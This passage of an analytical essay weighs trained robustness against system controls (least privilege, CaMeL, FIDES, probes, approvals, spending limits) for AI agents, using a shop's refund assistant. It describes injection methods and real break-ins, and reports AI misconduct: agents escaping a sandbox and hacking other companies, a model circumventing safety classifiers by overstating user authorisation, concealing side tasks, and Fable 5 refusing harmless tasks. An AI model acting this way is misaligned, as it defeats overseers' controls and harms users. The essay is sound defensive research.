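Reasoning usually helped, sometimes a great deal, but in two of the seven comparisons attacks succeeded more often with it on. Moonshot released the reasoning version of Kimi K2 later as a separate model, so extra training may explain part of that gap. The Opus 5 results also include some answers from the fallback model. Young's review of earlier studies also found mixed results. Reasoning tends to help against general attacks, but some attacks exploit the reasoning itself. In one study, such an attack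 cut refusals from 98% to below 2%.

A testing error had hidden some of the benefit of reasoning. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs of the Claude 5 models "without thinking" had allowed them to reason. The July card reported an attack success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 on the graphical interface without reasoning, but the corrected rate is 3.57%.

The evidence therefore supports OpenClaw's advice to use the latest generation more than its advice to use the best tier. For the shop, a new, cheaper model trained heavily against injections could be a better choice than an older flagship. The shop should leave reasoning on unless tests of its own assistant show that reasoning makes it worse at resisting attacks.

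### The damage a stronger model can do

A more capable model may also do more harm once an attacker has taken control of it. The expected harm from an attack is its probability of success multiplied by the damage it does if it succeeds. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the success rate within 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%. The move would therefore reduce expected harm unless a hijacked Opus 5 did at least 2.75 times as much damage as a hijacked Opus 4.8.

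For some agents, a stronger model might make a successful injection more harmful. A coding agent that is better at finding security holes is also better at exploiting them for an attacker. Anthropic accepts a version of this point in its card for Opus 5. It found that Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback behaved slightly worse on some dimensions than Opus 5 alone, but judged the combination safer because Opus 4.8 has "reduced capabilities". That judgment covered safety in general, not just injection.

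More capable models may also be better at hiding what they do. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing a secret side task without detection, which is what many injections ask an agent to do. In the competition, however, the more capable Claude models were worse at this. After taking the harmful action, Haiku 4.5 wrote a final message that passed the judge's tests, including concealment, 41.9% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Opus 4.5. These results don't contradict each other, because the Mythos tests measured how well a model can hide a task when told to, while the competition measured what models did under attack.

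The shop has less reason to worry about this than a software company does. If its assistant can only look up orders and issue refunds, an attacker who hijacks Opus 5 can't steal much more than one who hijacks Haiku.

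## Controls outside the model

Giving the shop's assistant only two tools is a system-level control, a safeguard outside the model. Other such controls include setting an agent's plan before it reads anything a stranger wrote, checking for signs of an attack, and asking a person before the agent acts.

Some of these controls are ordinary software rules, which give the same answer every time, while others are AI models, which make mistakes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. That standard seems too strict for a shop that could lose a few refunds, but reasonable for a company whose agent has access to its bank account.

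### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its job. The shop's assistant would be safer with a refund tool that accepts only an order number than with one that can refund any amount to any card. The tool's own code would check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and is less than thirty days old, then return the money to the card that paid. The customer with the four-month-old coat could persuade the model and still not get a refund.

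The rule makes the assistant less useful, though. The shop also refunds damaged goods at any time, and the code can't check whether a coat is torn. The shop must either send those claims to an employee or let the model decide, in which case customers can try to fool it again.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* pairs least privilege with complete mediation, in which software outside the model checks every request and cannot be bypassed. If the shop added a tool for store credit and forgot to apply the thirty-day rule to it, the coat's owner could get around the rule by asking for store credit. For agents that run programs or open files, operators can add a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw recommends a sandbox but leaves it off by default.

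Two rules of thumb from 2025 help operators decide which permissions to remove. In June, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. An attacker may be able to trick an agent that has all three into sending out private data, and removing any one blocks the theft. If the shop adds an email tool, its assistant has all three. Restricting emails to the address on the customer's account would help, but chat replies are also external communication, and the attacker may be the one reading them. The shop therefore also needs to limit the assistant to the logged-in customer's own records.

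Meta published its Rule of Two that October, under which an agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule covers changes as well as leaks, so it applies to an attacker who wants refunds rather than data. But like most customer-service agents, the shop's assistant needs all three to do its job, so following the rule mainly means adding supervision.

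Counting by session also leaves a gap if the agent has a memory, because the agent can carry an attacker's text into a new session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a malicious document or website plant an instruction in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

Permissions are harder to set for a general-purpose agent than for a phone app. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent's needs change with every request. An agent posting a comment on a page needs only write access to that page's comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the page, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its prompt may contain untrusted text that could influence which permissions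 it gets. Clearing the prompt first is safer but discards useful context.

Agents that operate a screen are also harder to control, because a rule about clicks can't distinguish a click that closes a window from one that sends money. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the browser's messages to websites, where the purpose of an action is clearer. The shop has an easier task because its assistant does the same few jobs every day.

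### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what an agent can do for each particular request. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model that plans and never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to check the courier's note on her order and email her the collection time. With CaMeL, the process would go like this:

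1. A planning model reads the customer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the courier's note, extracts the collection time and emails it to the address on her account.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the tools and stores the results, but the planning model never sees them.
3. To extract the time, the interpreter gives the note to a reading model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
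4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The collection time inherits the labels of the courier's note.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policies. For example, the shop might allow emails to the address on the account but require approval for an address that came from a courier's note.

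If the note contains a hidden instruction to refund the order, the assistant won't issue a refund, because the program has no refund step and the reading model can't add one. The labels protect against a subtler attack, which CaMeL's designers found would work on Willison's original design. In that design, if the customer asked the assistant to use an email address given in the note, a malicious note could make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the program would follow its plan and send the email to the wrong person. The labels let the interpreter detect that the address came from untrusted text and ask for approval.

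*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's guarantee control-flow integrity. It means that the agent's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, something training can't guarantee. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan includes one email for a late parcel and another for a lost one, the courier's note can determine which email the customer gets, but it can't add a third.

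However, the guarantee depends on the user being honest. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, list this among CaMeL's gaps in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and it's a large one for the shop. The planning model treats the customer's message as a trusted instruction, so it may write a late refund into the plan if a customer demands one. Only the policy on the refund tool would then stop the payment. CaMeL also wouldn't protect the customer who pastes a seller's warranty letter into the chat, because the planning model would read the letter as part of her request.

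Microsoft's system, FIDES, also uses labels but lets the planner choose one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give rules for combining labels. Anything the agent derives from two pieces of data is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy piece, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

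If the assistant combines a customer's order with a fraud note that only employees may read, only employees may read the result. Once untrusted text enters the planner's prompt, the policies can block consequential actions such as refunds. To avoid such blocks where possible, FIDES stores untrusted text outside the prompt and lets a model without tools answer narrow questions about it, such as yes-or-no questions.

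With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without the policy checks, some practical attacks still worked. Someone therefore has to write and update the policies, which Tallam and Miller expect to be difficult for companies with hundreds of tools.

### What a fixed plan costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, gave each agent CaMeL, and ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with a planted attack.

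| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, with CaMeL | Attack success, without CaMeL | Attack success, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

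CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but with it GPT-4.1 completed only half as many tasks and GPT-5.5 completed about a sixth fewer. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models cope better with CaMeL's constraints. Results on their other benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance, support this only partly. GPT-5.5 lost 5 percentage points there, but Fable 5 lost 21, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 did.

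The results for GPT-5.5 also raise the question of whether a robust model needs CaMeL. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks with CaMeL, though none of the benchmark's attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this zero success rate may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks. For a strong model, then, CaMeL's benefit comes mostly from stopping attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, and nobody has measured the size of that benefit.

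Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to settle on a plan too early. For example, if a courier's note says that a parcel has gone back to the warehouse, an ordinary assistant can look up the warehouse's opening hours, but an assistant using CaMeL can do so only if the planning model anticipated that possibility. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even larger loss of ordinary tasks in its own AgentDojo run, where CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison, so the result may understate CaMeL's performance.

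Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that plans for these agents needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The paper reports keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance with five attempts per task, and 28% with one. Attackers could also disguise an advertisement as something the plan already told the agent to click, such as a cookie notice, and two extra checks did not reliably stop this. A version based on FIDES solved a similar share of tasks but used almost 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the CaMeL version used about twice as many.

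The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads courier notes and another that sends emails. If the first agent writes "send the customer this update" and pastes in the note, the second agent's planning model reads the note as part of its trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An instruction planted in a database of job applicants made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. All the successful attacks on CaMeL in the table worked this way.

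To fix this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack in the benchmark then succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's fell to 24.7%. The interpreter can also miss some indirect effects of untrusted data, so the implementation doesn't fully provide the guarantee.

OpenClaw advises users to have an agent without tools summarise untrusted text and pass the summary to the main agent. This arrangement is simpler but has a similar weakness. The agent that reads the original text can't use tools, but a stranger can still influence the summary, which the main agent reads in its prompt.

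*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison reviewed, proposes six designs for safer agents. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommends looking for narrower agents that are still useful. The shop's assistant could be one of these, since a few prepared plans would cover most of its work.

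### Detecting attacks

Detection leaves the agent free to change its plan as it learns more. Operators can check incoming text, the agent's actions, whole conversations or the history of an account. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, now by default combines the company's probes for incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, in a setting called auto mode.

Anthropic's September coding test with the newer Shade attacker shows how much the probes help. The last column is the proportional reduction in the attack success rate when probes are added. All four models used written reasoning.

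| Model | Attack attempts that succeeded, without probes | With probes | Share of successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

The probes helped Sonnet 5, the most robust of these models without them, far less than the others. With two layers of defence,

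P(attack succeeds) = P(model is fooled) × P(probes miss the attack, given that it fools the model).

If the layers worked independently, the last term would be the same for every model. The probes missed about 20% of the attacks that fooled Opus 5. At that miss rate, attack success against Sonnet 5 would have fallen from 19.47% to 3.9%, but it fell only to 15.76%, four times as high.

A likely reason is that the model and the probes catch many of the same attacks. Suppose 75 of 100 attacks are crude, 25 are subtle, and the probes catch only the crude ones. The probes would prevent 75 successful attacks on a model that resists none, but they would add nothing to a model that already resists the crude ones. An operator who multiplies the failure rates of the two layers may therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

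Other results complicate this explanation. With reasoning off, attacks fooled Sonnet 5 twice as often, yet the probes stopped only 7% of the successful attacks, so a less robust model doesn't always benefit more. The probes may also just be good at catching attacks that work on Opus 4.8, the fallback for every model here except Sonnet 5. Against the older Shade attacker, the probes stopped 70% to 85% of successful attacks on all four models with reasoning on, although for Sonnet 5 that was a fall from only about 24 successes to 7.

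Even with probes in place, the newer attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5, in 36 against Fable 5.1 and in 35 against Sonnet 5. But most operators would notice a user making 200 attempts at one goal.

An attack must get past both the probes, which check incoming text, and the action classifier, which checks outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that it must defeat them "independently" because they check different things, but their failures could still be correlated. The combination worked very well in the browser test, where only one attack succeeded against any of the four models with auto mode on.

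A model can also interfere with the checks on its actions. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A hijacked agent might do the same for an attacker, so an action classifier shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its permissions.

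Account-level monitoring can catch attackers who spread their attempts over several conversations. OpenAI sets stricter limits on cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk and monitors a wider context for those users. The shop could count the refused refund requests on each account and send persistent customers to an employee. An attacker could get around the count by opening new accounts, but if refunds require a purchase, each new account costs money.

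Every detector also raises false alarms, and these can far outnumber the real attacks. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Among a million messages, it would flag 90 attacks and almost 10,000 honest messages, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The shop might accept that if an alarm only triggers another automatic check, but not if it ends the conversation. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

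Filters that look for instructions may also miss planted false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that one such filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of 935 planted instructions but none of 108 attacks that planted false data.

### Asking a person

An approval step helps only if the person approving the action isn't the attacker. If a courier's note tells the assistant to send a customer's details elsewhere, asking the customer for permission could stop the attack. Asking a customer to approve their own late refund would be useless, so an employee has to make that decision.

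People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Willison worries that users will start approving everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of checks to reduce the number of requests. The agent could read low-risk information after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and need strong approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The shop could let the assistant look up orders and issue small refunds within the rules, and have employees review only large or unusual refunds.

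Approval also requires someone to be available. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When a business uses the model through the programming interface, the task stops. A support assistant built that way might leave a customer without an answer when no staff are on duty.

### Break-ins and the missing controls

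*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products. In all eleven, the product failed to control where information could go, and in at least six the agent had more permissions than it needed. The researchers picked the cases to illustrate their principles, so these counts don't show how common each failure is.

One of the eleven, from 2025, affected Claude Code. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted one. An instruction hidden in a code file could get Claude Code to use that command to send a developer's secret keys to an attacker. A block on connections to unfamiliar servers would have stopped the leak despite this mistake.

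In July 2026, the company Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant ran certain built-in tasks in response to a click, without checking that the user had made it. Another extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's emails, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking", the assistant would do this silently. The missing control was a check on who had made the request, and a model better at recognising injections might not have helped, because the assistant was carrying out a task that Anthropic had built in.

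In 2026, OpenAI's own agents carried out a more serious break-in, without an outside attacker. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with some of the models' usual safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their isolated environment through shared infrastructure and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident.

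OpenAI later built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training therefore left the sandbox with fewer attempts to block. But a sandbox has to withstand attacks from the agent inside it as well as from outsiders, and that becomes harder as models get better at finding security holes.

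### Harm within the rules

Permissions and fixed plans can't prevent harm from actions that the operator allows. When a customer lies about a torn coat to get a refund, the refund is still a permitted use of the tool. With CaMeL, a malicious courier's note can still make the reading model return the wrong collection time, so the customer makes a wasted trip. A limit on the number or value of refunds reduces the loss from fraud, but it also affects honest customers with several damaged parcels.

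Even without calling a tool, a hijacked assistant could promise a discount that the shop never offered, insult a customer or steer her towards one seller's kettle. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary of a malicious document could repeat its instructions to an employee, who might follow them. They propose scanning the answer for suspicious links and commands, but this reintroduces the missed attacks and false alarms that come with detection.

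In many jailbreaks, the harm is the text itself, so limits on the agent's tools don't prevent it. A thirty-day limit on the refund tool, for example, doesn't stop a customer from persuading the shop's assistant to explain how to build a weapon. The outside controls that can still help are classifiers that scan the conversation and monitoring that leads to a ban, though the ban may come only after the customer has the answer.

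## Whether the model or the system around it should carry the load

The main participants in this debate now all want both a model that resists attacks and some controls around it. They disagree about which of the two should still protect people when the other fails.

### Who holds which position

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the strictest position. It argues that developers should treat the model "as an untrusted component", much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. They should assume that the model might request any action, and build software that blocks the forbidden ones. The researchers accept that a robust model reduces the burden on the other defences, but they don't want security to depend on it.

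David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to plan as if a successful injection gave the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. Most of the design effort should therefore go into "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards". David C also recommends measures that only make attacks harder, such as marking text from outside sources, but warns against any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection.

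OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 also recommends controls around the model. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it limits what any one worker can give away. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same job would have. But the guidance also reports that most of the attacks OpenAI sees on ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, so the controls mainly deal with attacks that get past the training. Three months earlier, OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", and gave this as a reason to keep training against automated attackers. David C starts from the same difficulty but concludes that developers should look for guarantees outside the model.

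Anthropic promotes both the model's own resistance and the safeguards around it. In July its engineer Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the headline result of zero successful browser attacks holds only with auto mode on. Both of auto mode's layers are trained classifiers, so Opus 5 with auto mode depends on learned judgment throughout, although Claude Code also has permission rules and an optional sandbox.

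After hackmyclaw, Willison granted that the companies' training does "appear effective", but he still advised against deployments where an injection could do irreversible damage. Fewer successful attacks alone wouldn't meet his standard, which is whether the operator can undo the harm.

Schneier's emphasis has changed more. In August 2025 he wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That October, he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argued that each proposed fix gives attackers something new to exploit (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Attackers can copy the markers that developers put around untrusted text, or claim a high rank when developers rank instructions. By July 2026, Schneier on Security still called prevention impossible in general but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".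 These statements are compatible, because a model can stop nearly every attack that people try and still be insecure against someone who keeps looking for one that works.

### The case for relying on the system

People who want to rely on the system around the model often begin by pointing out that a determined attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defence has to work every time. This is a serious problem when one success is very valuable, as with a stolen password. It matters less for refunds, where each success earns one refund and the attacker may lose an account with each failure. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool requests can give the operator an early warning. The warning is weaker when an attacker sends one email to thousands of people's assistants, because each person sees only one attempt.

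They also argue that a low success rate is not a guarantee. The rate covers only the attackers in the test, and Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker raised Opus 5's rate from under 3% to over 90%. A refund tool with a $200 limit would block a $201 refund regardless of the attacker.

However, the tool can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the policy expresses what the operator really wants, the code that enforces it works, and no request bypasses that code. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, described failures of this kind in the talk that Poireault reported. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission for everything the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it.

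The model and the system around it fail differently, though, and this seems to matter more than the appeal to guarantees alone. Engineers can read a rule, check it against a specification and tighten it without loosening anything else. If the shop lowers its refund limit from $200 to $20, the tool still blocks every refund it blocked before. Training doesn't guarantee that improving a model in one respect won't weaken it in another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, though more capable than the earlier Opus 5, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily. A customer who pretends to be the shop's manager is making that kind of claim.

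The argument is weakest where it appeals to the record of broken defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says attackers keep breaking defences "without a substantial increase in attacker effort". But the UK's AI Security Institute took about 40 times as long to break the later of two systems it compared, and much of what protected that system was also trained. That much extra effort may be enough to protect a shop's chat agent.

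Finally, cutting an agent's permissions protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an agent handles someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. The rule suits the shop, where the assistant may process the return of an undamaged coat within thirty days because customers are entitled to that return, but may not rule on damage claims because customers can't decide their own. Under the same rule, a personal agent would lose nearly all its powers as soon as it opened a stranger's email.

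### The case for relying on the model

The best argument for relying on the model is that permissions can't account for meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes most of this. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in the circumstances, which no formal policy language can express. The rule must be translated into one that software can check, and existing methods usually leave this to another language model without verifying the result. Filters have a related problem. OpenAI compares detecting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, whereas the model at least has access to the conversation.

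A control can still limit the harm from a lie without detecting it, as a refund limit does. This works for harms that software can count in dollars, customer records or new recipients, but not for an insult or bad advice.

Strict designs also take away much of what people want from an agent. With CaMeL's fixed plans, GPT-4.1 completed about half as many ordinary tasks. Systems that label data also face what the systems researchers call label explosion. A model mixes everything in its prompt, and no reliable method yet shows which inputs influenced which words of the output, so the software must give the output every label that any input had. If a personal agent reads a bank statement and a stranger's email, then writes to the user's sister about dinner, the message counts as both private and untrusted, and a strict policy would block it.

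Operators can allow exceptions, for instance by letting a person approve the release of one private fact, though authorising each exception safely remains a hard problem. But the loss of usefulness mainly affects general-purpose agents, and customers of a narrow agent like the shop's assistant would hardly notice it.

An agent can also give a harmful answer without using a tool. The systems researchers limit their position to actions, and leave aside flattery, falsehoods and deception by the model. Classifiers outside the model, such as those OpenAI uses against cyber abuse, can still help, but they are trained models too, and attackers can try to fool them in much the same way. Here, a safeguard's location matters less than whether the operator can say exactly what is forbidden. Ordinary software can enforce an exact rule, but some model has to use judgment when there isn't one.

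Some people go further and argue that a capable enough agent will break out of whatever contains it, so only its own good behaviour can keep people safe. They can cite the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents used a service for downloading software packages to pass messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate and to reach the wider internet. The systems researchers reply that blocking the agents' direct connections left the containment incomplete, because the service could make outside requests on their behalf. That diagnosis is fair, and it also shows how much an operator has to get right when an agent can use large, general-purpose services. The shop, with its two tools, mostly avoids this burden.

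### The shop assistant: a better model or a lower limit

Suppose the shop has put its thirty-day rule into the refund tool's code. The assistant still decides damage claims up to $200, and an employee handles anything larger. Suppose also that people make 1,000 attempts a month to talk the assistant into a refund they aren't owed, that 1% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the full $200. Then

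expected monthly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success = 1,000 × 0.01 × $200 = $2,000.

If the attempts are similar, they tend to succeed or fail together, which makes good and bad months more extreme but doesn't change this average.

The shop could switch to a model that is ten times as robust or lower its limit to a tenth of its current level. The bottom row of the table covers a month in which somebody finds an attack that works half the time and shares it.

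| | Now | Model ten times as robust | Limit ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in an ordinary month | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Loss per success | $200 | $200 | $20 |
| Loss in an ordinary month | $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Loss in a month with a shared attack | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

In ordinary months the better model and the lower limit each save the shop $1,800, so the choice depends on what they cost. If the assistant has 50,000 conversations a month and the better model adds one cent to each, the model costs $500. The lower limit sends more honest customers to an employee, and reviewing 1,100 extra claims at $3 each costs $3,300, more than the limit saves. On these figures, the model is the better purchase.

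A shop that sells phone cases might come to the opposite conclusion. If only 100 honest claims a month fell between $20 and $200, reviewing them would cost $300, and the lower limit would cost $200 a month less than the stronger model. When both options save the same amount, the stronger model is the better choice only if its extra price per conversation, multiplied by the number of conversations, is less than the cost of the extra reviews.

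A shared attack can also reverse the first shop's choice. The table pessimistically assumes that the better model gives no protection against shared attacks, so in a month with one, the lower limit saves $90,000 and the model saves nothing. The limit costs $2,800 a month more than the model, so it is the better purchase if shared attacks occur in more than 2,800/90,000, or about 3%, of months, which is roughly once in 32 months. If the better model also made shared attacks rarer, that threshold would be higher.

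The shop may be able to protect itself more cheaply by having its refund software pause automatic payments whenever the day's total rises well above normal, until an employee reviews them. Five hundred stolen refunds of $200 would add more than $3,000 a day to its payments, so the pause would end a large theft within a day or so. It would cost little in ordinary months. An attacker could trigger the pause to hold up other people's refunds, but wouldn't earn anything from that. With the pause, the first shop could keep its $200 limit and spend its money on the better model.

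Some of the ten successes may be plain lies about torn coats, which a more robust model wouldn't stop. If half are, the more robust model saves only $900, while the lower limit still saves $1,800. A tenfold improvement may also be too much to expect from a new model. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, according to Anthropic, single attempts succeeded 0.4% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.1% against Fable 5.1, a fourfold difference. That benchmark used planted text, so it doesn't show how either model would handle a customer who argues.

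Ordinary losses alone would rarely justify buying both improvements, because once either has cut the loss to $200, the other can save only another $180.

### A companion or tutoring chat with no tools

Lowering a refund limit does not protect a tutoring service or a companion bot, because the harm is in the reply itself. The likely attackers are the service's own users, such as a student who wants the tutor to write an essay it is only supposed to discuss, or a teenager who tries to draw the companion bot into sexual role-play.

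Most of the protection here has to come from training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to follow its rules for users under 18, including rules against romantic role-play and against the model presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. In OpenAI's tests, drawn from difficult real conversations, Astra followed these rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

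Controls outside the model still help. ChatGPT limits some sensitive content for teenagers, suggests breaks and offers parental controls. It also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, so opening a new chat doesn't erase them. But most of these controls need judgment too, starting with a guess at the user's age. A cap on conversation length would be easy to enforce and would limit gradual escalation, but people who use an AI companion tend to want long conversations.

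A simple filter can miss subtle failures. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user repeatedly reworded a request for a list of political supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but in its refusals it described how someone could put such a list together. A filter looking for fake names would have found none. Preventing this failure takes a model that understands why the list is harmful, or a second model that does.

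The operator should also make sure that a chat without tools has no other way to send data out. In the memory attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, the app leaked conversations by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text. Requesting the image sent that text to the attacker's server, even though displaying images isn't usually considered a tool. Blocking images from unknown addresses prevents this kind of leak more reliably than training the model to avoid it.

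### A personal agent with email and payments

A personal agent that reads mail, sends mail and pays bills has access to private data, takes in text from strangers and can do irreversible harm. Researchers keep finding ways to break AI agents. Constantin reported that four teams did so within ten days in July 2026, each in a different way.

For payments, a spending limit is hard to beat. Suppose an agent can spend the $20,000 in its owner's account and receives 100 malicious emails a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 9.5%, so the expected loss is about $1,900 a year. A model ten times as robust would cut this to about $200. If the bank's own app required approval for anything beyond $200 a week, and the owner noticed a theft within the week, the expected loss would be about $20. The owner can set that limit in a minute. Achieving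 the same reduction through the model alone would require one about a hundred times as robust, and nobody sells a model that far ahead of the current best.

However, the approval has to come from the bank's software. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that could lead an agent to do something its user hadn't authorised. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The table gives the share of tests with each outcome.

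| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For transactions, adding the policy to the older model helped almost as much as switching to the newer one. The policy is only text in the prompt, and the model decides when it applies, so this result isn't evidence for controls outside the model. Even Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests. Software that held every payment until the user approved it wouldn't depend on the model's decision to ask. The tests covered overreach, not injection, and OpenAI made them deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary use.

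Email is harder to protect because a leak can look like an ordinary message and has no dollar value to cap. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an injection disguised as routine office mail about a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for research into the day's emails. Newer models resist injections much better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But an agent that reads mail from anyone may face more than 15 attempts.

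How the agent connects to its accounts also affects these odds. Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface and never when it called tools directly. The scenarios differed, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that sends mail through a dedicated tool is probably safer than one that operates a mail website.

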